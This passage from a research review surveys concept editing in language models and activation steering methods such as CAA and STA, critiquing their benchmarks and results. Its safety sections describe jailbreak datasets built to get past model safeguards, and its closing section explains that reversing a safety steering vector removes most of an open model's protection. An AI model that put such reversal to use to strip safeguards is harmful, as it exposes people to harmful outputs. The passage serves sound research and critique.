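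### Tracing "publisher" through the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the parts of Llama-2-7B-Chat that handle concepts. They used causal tracing, a technique from the paper that introduced ROME. It has three steps:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The definition of publisher is". The researchers save the hidden state of every token at each of the 32 layers.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input representation of "publisher", which normally makes the correct answer less probable.
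3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

The indirect effect of that hidden state is the probability of the answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Suppose the noise cuts the probability from 0.60 to 0.10, and restoring one state raises it to 0.40. The indirect effect is then 0.30. Repeating the third step for every token and layer shows where the information matters.

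They made separate maps for the two main parts of each layer. Attention moves information between tokens, while the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. ROME and MEMIT change only MLP weights.

When the model had to name an instance's type, MLPs mattered most early and attention later. When it had to define "publisher", both mattered early. When it had to say whether an instance was a type of publisher, the strong attention effects moved to roughly the first ten layers. Wang and colleagues infer that early attention helps link instances to concepts. If so, editing MLPs could change a definition without changing that link. In *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023) had similarly found relations between entities in attention layers as well as MLPs.

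However, the evidence for concepts is thin. The main analysis covers only "publisher", averaged over its instances, and an appendix reports similar results for "school". These are two of 452 concepts, and both are kinds of organisation. The explanation also fits the editing results poorly. Fine-tuning and ROME both changed a single MLP layer, yet their Instance Change scores were very far apart, so the difference can't be due to one of them editing attention.

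### Many edits in a row

Wang and colleagues list several limits of their work. They reset the model after every edit, tested no large models, and left out abstract concepts such as rules and emotions. They also call their account of how models learn concepts cursory.

In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried ConceptEdit without the resets. They applied up to 200 ROME edits in a row to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested all the edits at the end. They also tested PRUNE, their own remedy.

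| Edits | Reliability, ROME | Instance Change, ROME | Reliability, with PRUNE | Instance Change, with PRUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.15% | 25% | 75.66% | 25% |
| 50 | 55.42% | 12% | 56.51% | 8% |
| 100 | 28.25% | 10% | 46.22% | 20% |
| 200 | 10.14% | −8.99% | 35.82% | 32% |

After 200 edits with ROME alone, the model also scored zero on mathematical reasoning, open question answering and natural language inference. Performance fell faster than it had with factual edits.

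Ma and colleagues attribute the problem to the accumulation of changes. Each edit adds a matrix to the original weights W, so after N edits the weights are W + ΔW₁ + … + ΔW_N. They track the condition number of this sum, which is the ratio of its largest singular value, σ_max, to its smallest, σ_min. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches inputs in different directions. When the condition number is high, a small disturbance can have a large effect. Repeated edits increase σ_max and leave σ_min almost unchanged. PRUNE therefore shrinks any singular value of the accumulated edits that exceeds the largest one in W. This preserved most of the model's general abilities, but the model still lost about two-thirds of the definitions after 200 edits.

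In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) multiply W by an orthogonal matrix R instead of adding a matrix to it. R rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them, so RW has the same condition number as W. After 4,000 edits in the inter version of ConceptEdit, Llama-3-8B had a reliability of 78.59% with this method and zero with ROME or MEMIT. The new method reached 98.87% on CounterFact, a set of false facts, so concepts were again harder to edit.

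There are only 452 concepts, so a run of 4,000 edits presumably changed the same ones many times, which may have made the test easier. Xu and colleagues also don't report Instance Change, so their result covers only definitions.

### Do related answers change?

Another group, Niu, Peng and colleagues (2025), takes up the original question directly in *RelEdit*, which tests whether an edited model can reason about related concepts and instances. They find that existing methods struggle. Their best results came from MICE, a simple method that stores edited concepts outside the model and prompts it to answer in line with them. This result is more encouraging for prompting than the 3.76% in Wang and colleagues' table, though the two benchmarks measure different things.

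One could object that ConceptEdit is unfair because its definitions are false, so a model that still calls Victoria University Press a publisher is correct. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* by teaching models true facts. Their benchmark has 1,090 cultural concepts, such as the nadaswaram, a wind instrument, and each edit teaches a model to name a concept it had failed to recognise in a picture.

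Most methods succeeded with nearly every edit, and several also worked on new pictures of the same concept. But the models rarely became better at using what they knew about the concept, for example when asked in which region people play "this wind instrument" at weddings. Scores on such related questions ranged from 7% to 28%. In a sample, 77% to 88% of answers were the same before and after editing, and the rest got worse about as often as they got better. The false definitions in ConceptEdit therefore can't be the only reason edits fail to spread to related questions, although learning a name for a picture is a different task from learning a new definition.

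## Steering a model through selected internal features

Editing a fact or a concept replaces a particular answer. A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests has no single answer to replace, because people can phrase such requests in many ways. Developers usually prompt the model to behave responsibly, but small changes in wording can alter the prompt's effect, and attackers look for requests that get around it. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025), joint first authors Mengru Wang and Ziwen Xu and their colleagues change the model's hidden states instead.

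Their method, Steering Target Atoms (STA), splits an existing kind of steering vector into many simpler features and keeps only those that seem to matter for the target behaviour.

### A vector from pairs of answers

The existing method is Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024. It needs questions with two prepared answers each, a positive one that shows the wanted behaviour and a negative one that doesn't. The model reads both, and the software records the hidden state at a chosen layer. The steering vector is the difference, averaged over all the pairs:

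v = h_pos − h_neg

When the model answers a new question, the software adds this vector to its hidden state h:

ĥ = h + λv

The multiplier λ sets the strength, and a negative λ pushes the model the other way. Persona vectors follow much the same recipe.

Safe and unsafe answers also differ in ways unrelated to safety. Refusals may be shorter and more apologetic, for example, and averaging over many pairs of answers doesn't remove a difference that most pairs share. Models also seem to represent more concepts than a hidden state has dimensions, so the concepts have to overlap, and steering towards one can disturb others.

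### Splitting the vector into atoms

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this overlap. Its encoder turns the hidden state into a much longer list of feature activations, a, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them:

a = JumpReLU(h·W_enc + b_enc)

h ≈ a·W_dec + b_dec

W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_dec are learned parameters, and JumpReLU sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt state and the number of active features, so only a few features are active at a time. For scale, Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, trained a slightly different type of sparse autoencoder that turns 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features, with 256 active at once. Wang and colleagues used public sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 instead of training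 their own.

They call each feature an atom. It has an activation, a_j, and a direction, which is row j of W_dec. For each atom, STA makes two comparisons over N pairs of answers:

Δa_j = (1/N) · Σ (mean activation in the positive answer − mean activation in the negative answer)

Δf_j = share of positive answers that activate the atom − share of negative answers that do

STA keeps the atom, with the value Δa_j, only if Δa_j ≥ α and Δf_j ≥ β. It sets all other atoms to zero. Here is an invented example with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2:

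| Atom | Δa | Δf | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining a request | 1.6 | 0.60 | kept |
| Cooking | 0.9 | 0.02 | dropped, too rare |
| Polite opening | 0.2 | 0.40 | dropped, too weak |

A few safe answers happened to be about recipes and activated the cooking atom strongly, which raised its average. The atom for a polite opening is active in many safe answers, but only weakly. CAA's vector would contain all three directions, while STA's contains only the direction for declining a request, multiplied by 1.6.

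The last step turns the surviving atoms back into an ordinary steering vector:

v_STA = a_target·W_dec + b_dec

ĥ = h + λ·v_STA

The term b_dec is puzzling because it cancels out when one hidden state is subtracted from another, so a vector made of differences shouldn't need it. Including it would also push the model in the same direction whatever the target. Its inclusion may be a mistake in the notation.

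In the safety experiments, Wang and colleagues set each threshold at the top 35% of atoms. Out of tens of thousands of atoms, thousands could remain in the vector, so the selection is probably less precise than the name "target atoms" suggests.

### Safer answers, weaker arithmetic

Wang and colleagues tested safety on two datasets. SafeEdit combines nine categories of unsafe content with 48 kinds of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get past a model's safeguards. RealToxicPrompts contains text openings that often look innocent but tend to lead a model to produce toxic text. The defence rate is the share of cases in which the model avoids harmful output. One check for side effects used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. In the table, "pt" means a model with only basic training, and "it" means one also trained to follow instructions.

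| Model | Measure | No steering | Better prompt | CAA | STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-pt | Average defence rate | 59.97% | 63.24% | 79.88% | 83.45% |
| Gemma-2-9B-pt | GSM8K | 67.55% | 67.48% | 68.54% | 65.05% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Average defence rate | 83.89% | 88.58% | 95.12% | 97.56% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | GSM8K | 75.66% | 74.83% | 75.21% | 71.65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average defence rate | 59.08% | 61.14% | 70.74% | 72.23% |
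| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 43.97% | 41.55% | 44.35% | 39.35% |

STA has the best defence rate on every model, but CAA alone provides most of the gain. STA raises the rate by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points more than CAA does, but it also lowers the arithmetic score by 3.5 to 5 points more. These results fit poorly with the claim that selecting atoms gives finer control "with fewer side effects", especially since the two vectors had the same length.

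Wang and colleagues call the side effects minor. For example, they report that Gemma-2-9B-it's general performance falls from 51.04% to 49.12%. Each of these figures averages two percentages, the GSM8K and MMLU scores, with a fluency score of about 5. Without fluency, the average falls from 73.9% to 71.0%.

### Which threshold does the work?

Wang and colleagues also removed each threshold in turn. Together with their baseline that uses neither, this gives all four combinations:

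| Thresholds used | Gemma-2-9B-pt | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80.98% | 94.58% |
| Activation only | 81.16% | 94.65% |
| Frequency only | 83.50% | 97.52% |
| Both | 83.45% | 97.56% |

Nearly all the benefit of selection comes from the frequency threshold, presumably because it removes atoms like the cooking one, whose high average comes from a few unusual answers. The activation threshold makes almost no difference. Wang and colleagues write that activation matters more when data is scarce, but this comparison doesn't vary the amount of data. In a separate test, STA did slightly worse than CAA on SafeEdit with fewer than 32 examples and clearly better with more.

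Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) got different results in an outside test, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, which compared ways of choosing features to make a model less toxic. On Llama 2 7B, STA succeeded in 72.27% of cases, compared with 80.80% for selection by activation difference alone. On Gemma 2 2B the two were about equal. STA beat CAA on both models, so the results support using a sparse autoencoder more than they support the frequency threshold.

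Liu and colleagues also question taking only the highest-ranked features. They kept the top 50 and drew another 50 at random from the next 100, and some of these mixtures worked better than the top 100. One likely reason is that autoencoders often split a concept into several similar features, only some of which rank highly. Morise used a different selection rule for safety and found that six of the ten most influential features had no direct link to safety and responded to phrases such as "Thank you for sharing".

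### Fine-tuning, personality and length of reasoning

Steering is not always the best way to make a model safer. Wang and colleagues compared it with DPO and with supervised fine-tuning on good answers. Steering easily outperformed both on Gemma-2-9B-pt, where DPO reached only 69.76%. They report that it fell short of both on the instruction-trained version.

Their figures fully support this only for DPO, which reached 98.47% with almost no loss in arithmetic. SFT reached 94.62%, a little below CAA and STA, though its arithmetic score was the highest. A developer who can train the model therefore has good reason to prefer DPO. Steering could still help when added to DPO or when training is impractical. Four pairs of answers were enough to raise the SafeEdit defence rate of Gemma-2-9B-pt from 62.30% to 74.60%.

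The evidence beyond safety is thinner. For personality, Wang and colleagues tested "myopic reward", a preference for quick rewards over larger later ones, which is not among the traits in PersonalityEdit. The score was 48 without steering, 64 with a prompt and 74 with each of the three steering methods, so selecting atoms did not improve the result. The paper's conclusion lists personality among STA's successes, but its limitations section describes its effect on personality as limited.

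Another experiment changed how much reasoning a model writes before its answer. Reasoning models can write hundreds of words about a trivial sum. Wang and colleagues wrote one short and one long answer to "1 + 1 =", made a steering vector from the pair and applied it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Changing the vector's multiplier made the reasoning longer or shorter.

This vector came from CAA because the model had no public sparse autoencoder, so the result is not evidence for STA. The test used 20 GSM8K questions, each run five times, which is too few to be confident in the paper's claim that accuracy held up. At a multiplier of −2, the model tended to repeat its solutions until it hit the 3,000-token limit.

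### Steering compared with prompting

As the paper's title suggests, steering did much better than prompting in the safety test, which compared it with two prompts. One prompt came from earlier research and reminds the model to be a responsible AI system. The other came from a template that asks for a prompt to make a model mention a given concept, even out of context. That is an odd way to get a safety prompt, so the second was probably a weak baseline, but Wang and colleagues tried both prompts in several positions and reported the best result for each.

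They also tested converting prompts into vectors. The model processes the prompt followed by a space, then a space alone, and CAA or STA computes the difference between the hidden states at the space. The resulting vectors defended the model much better than the original prompts did.

This comparison is fairer because the prompt and the vector start from the same words. But only the vector has a multiplier, so it can apply the same content more strongly. With the automatic prompt, multipliers from −3 to 3 moved the defence rate on SafeEdit from about 61% to 100%, compared with its normal 70.37%.

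Wang and colleagues suggest that a prompt's influence fades as it passes through the layers, while steering acts directly on a chosen layer. Other research indicates that jailbreaks work by drawing the model's attention away from the harmful part of a request, and steering made the model attend more to that part. The explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether more attention is enough to produce refusals.

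They then measured how far each approach could move the model in either direction. Defence rates ranged from 58.80% to 83.40% with up to 16 examples in the prompt, and from 16.60% to 100% with multipliers between −10 and 10. The wider range is partly misleading, because multipliers below −8, which should make the model less safe, returned the defence rate to 100% by making the model produce repetitive, harmless nonsense.

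Above a multiplier of 5, the defence rate reached 100% but fluency dropped sharply. Wang and colleagues recommend 0 to 6 as a safe range that preserves fluency, but based on their own results, 5 would be a better upper limit.

### AxBench

The strongest evidence against this kind of steering came out a few months before the STA paper. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for making Gemma 2 models work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

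3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three ratings is zero, the whole score is zero, so a method gets no credit for gibberish that mentions the bridge. Averaged over 500 concepts and four combinations of model and layer, prompting scored 0.894. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, scored 0.615. A simple difference of averages, which is essentially CAA, scored 0.239, and sparse autoencoders scored 0.165.

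Wu and colleagues steered with one feature per concept and relied on automatic labels for each feature's meaning. They acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the weak result. STA needs no labels and combines many features, so AxBench didn't test the same method. The baseline that Wang and colleagues name after AxBench also differs from Wu and colleagues' method because it uses the differences for all features at once.

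Later studies have strengthened the case for sparse autoencoders. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, find that few features both respond well to patterns in the input and affect the output well. Filtering out features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times better. STA has no such filter, because it selects atoms by how they respond while the model reads prepared answers.

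Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features by matching them to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With better labels and a separate strength for each feature, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA on AxBench. They still trailed prompting, though Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the models had been trained to follow instructions.

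That point may also explain why the results for prompting differ between AxBench and the STA paper. The user requests in AxBench don't conflict with the prompt, while jailbreaks are designed to defeat it. Prompting could well work better for ordinary requests and steering better against jailbreaks.

### EasyEdit2 and two papers from 2026

The group has continued this work in three papers without Mao. EasyEdit2, its steering toolkit, includes both CAA and STA. Xu and colleagues report that CAA scored 64.72% and STA 63.55% in a safety test on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 58.29% without steering. The two methods were practically equal at making text more positive. STA's advantage in the original paper therefore seems to depend on the test. The toolkit could not apply STA to the other model, Qwen-2.5-7B. Xu and colleagues warn that a larger multiplier does not always help and can make behaviour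 unstable.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, look for the reason. They write fine-tuning, LoRA and steering as versions of one formula for a layer's output:

h_next = (W + m₁ΔW)·h + (b + m₂Δb)

Fine-tuning can change the weights W and the bias b, LoRA changes only W, and a steering vector amounts to a change in b. The researchers then separate the effects of increasing the multiplier on preference and utility. Preference is how much more probable an answer with the target behaviour is under the model than a matching answer without it. Utility is the model's ability to produce a sensible answer of either kind, which they estimate from the sum of the two probabilities.

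Suppose the two answers have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01. Preference is then ln(0.03/0.01), or 1.10. If stronger steering changes the probabilities to 0.009 and 0.001, preference doubles to 2.20, but their sum falls from 0.04 to 0.01, so utility drops. The measure is crude because it ignores the many other sensible answers that are possible.

In the experiments, preference rose steadily and then levelled off, while utility peaked near a multiplier of zero and declined on either side. Xu and colleagues propose that normal hidden states lie in a limited region and that strong steering pushes them outside it, where later layers can't process them properly. This would explain the loss of fluency that Wang and colleagues saw at large multipliers.

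Their remedy, SPLIT, trains the vector to increase preference while keeping both answers probable. On Gemma-2-9B, steering vectors trained with SPLIT scored 1.65 on AxBench, compared with 1.56 for the best rival method. When they trained weights or LoRA instead, the rival method scored marginally higher on that model.

The other 2026 paper is less favourable to steering. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, present SteerEval, a benchmark with three levels of detail. At the first level, the model might have to express autonomy. At the second, it has to do so by describing its own choices, and at the third, it has to use the word "self-authored". A language model scored the answers, and the overall score is again a harmonic mean, this time from 0 to 4. These are the averages for Gemma-2-9B:

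| Method | First level | Third level |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 2.76 | 0.07 |
| RePS, a trained steering vector | 2.94 | 1.72 |
| Prompting | about 3.0 | about 3.0 |

Steering can match or beat prompting when the goal is broad, but it falls far behind when the goal is specific. Although Xu and colleagues did not test STA, this result weakens the argument Wang and colleagues made a year earlier that steering is the more precise tool. Steering may have done so well in Wang and colleagues' experiments because resisting harmful requests is a broad goal.

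### Safety and misuse

In the STA paper's ethics statement, Mao and six co-authors write that steering can push a model towards malicious or safe behaviour, and they hope that people will identify and prevent malicious uses in advance. Overall, they expect "no significant ethical or societal implications", because their main aim is to make models safer and easier to control.

That is hard to reconcile with their own results. A negative multiplier cut the defence rate of Gemma-2-9B-it from 70.37% to 16.60%, so the vector used to protect a model can also remove most of its protection. An attacker would need only a few examples to make the vector and access to the model's hidden states, which anyone who downloads an open model has.

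Related papers are more direct about the risk. Morise warns that reversing a safety vector may increase unsafe behaviour and recommends extra safeguards on the model's output. The EasyEdit2 paper gives an example of steering that makes a safe model comply with a harmful request, and calls for rigorous safety checks whenever people use the toolkit.
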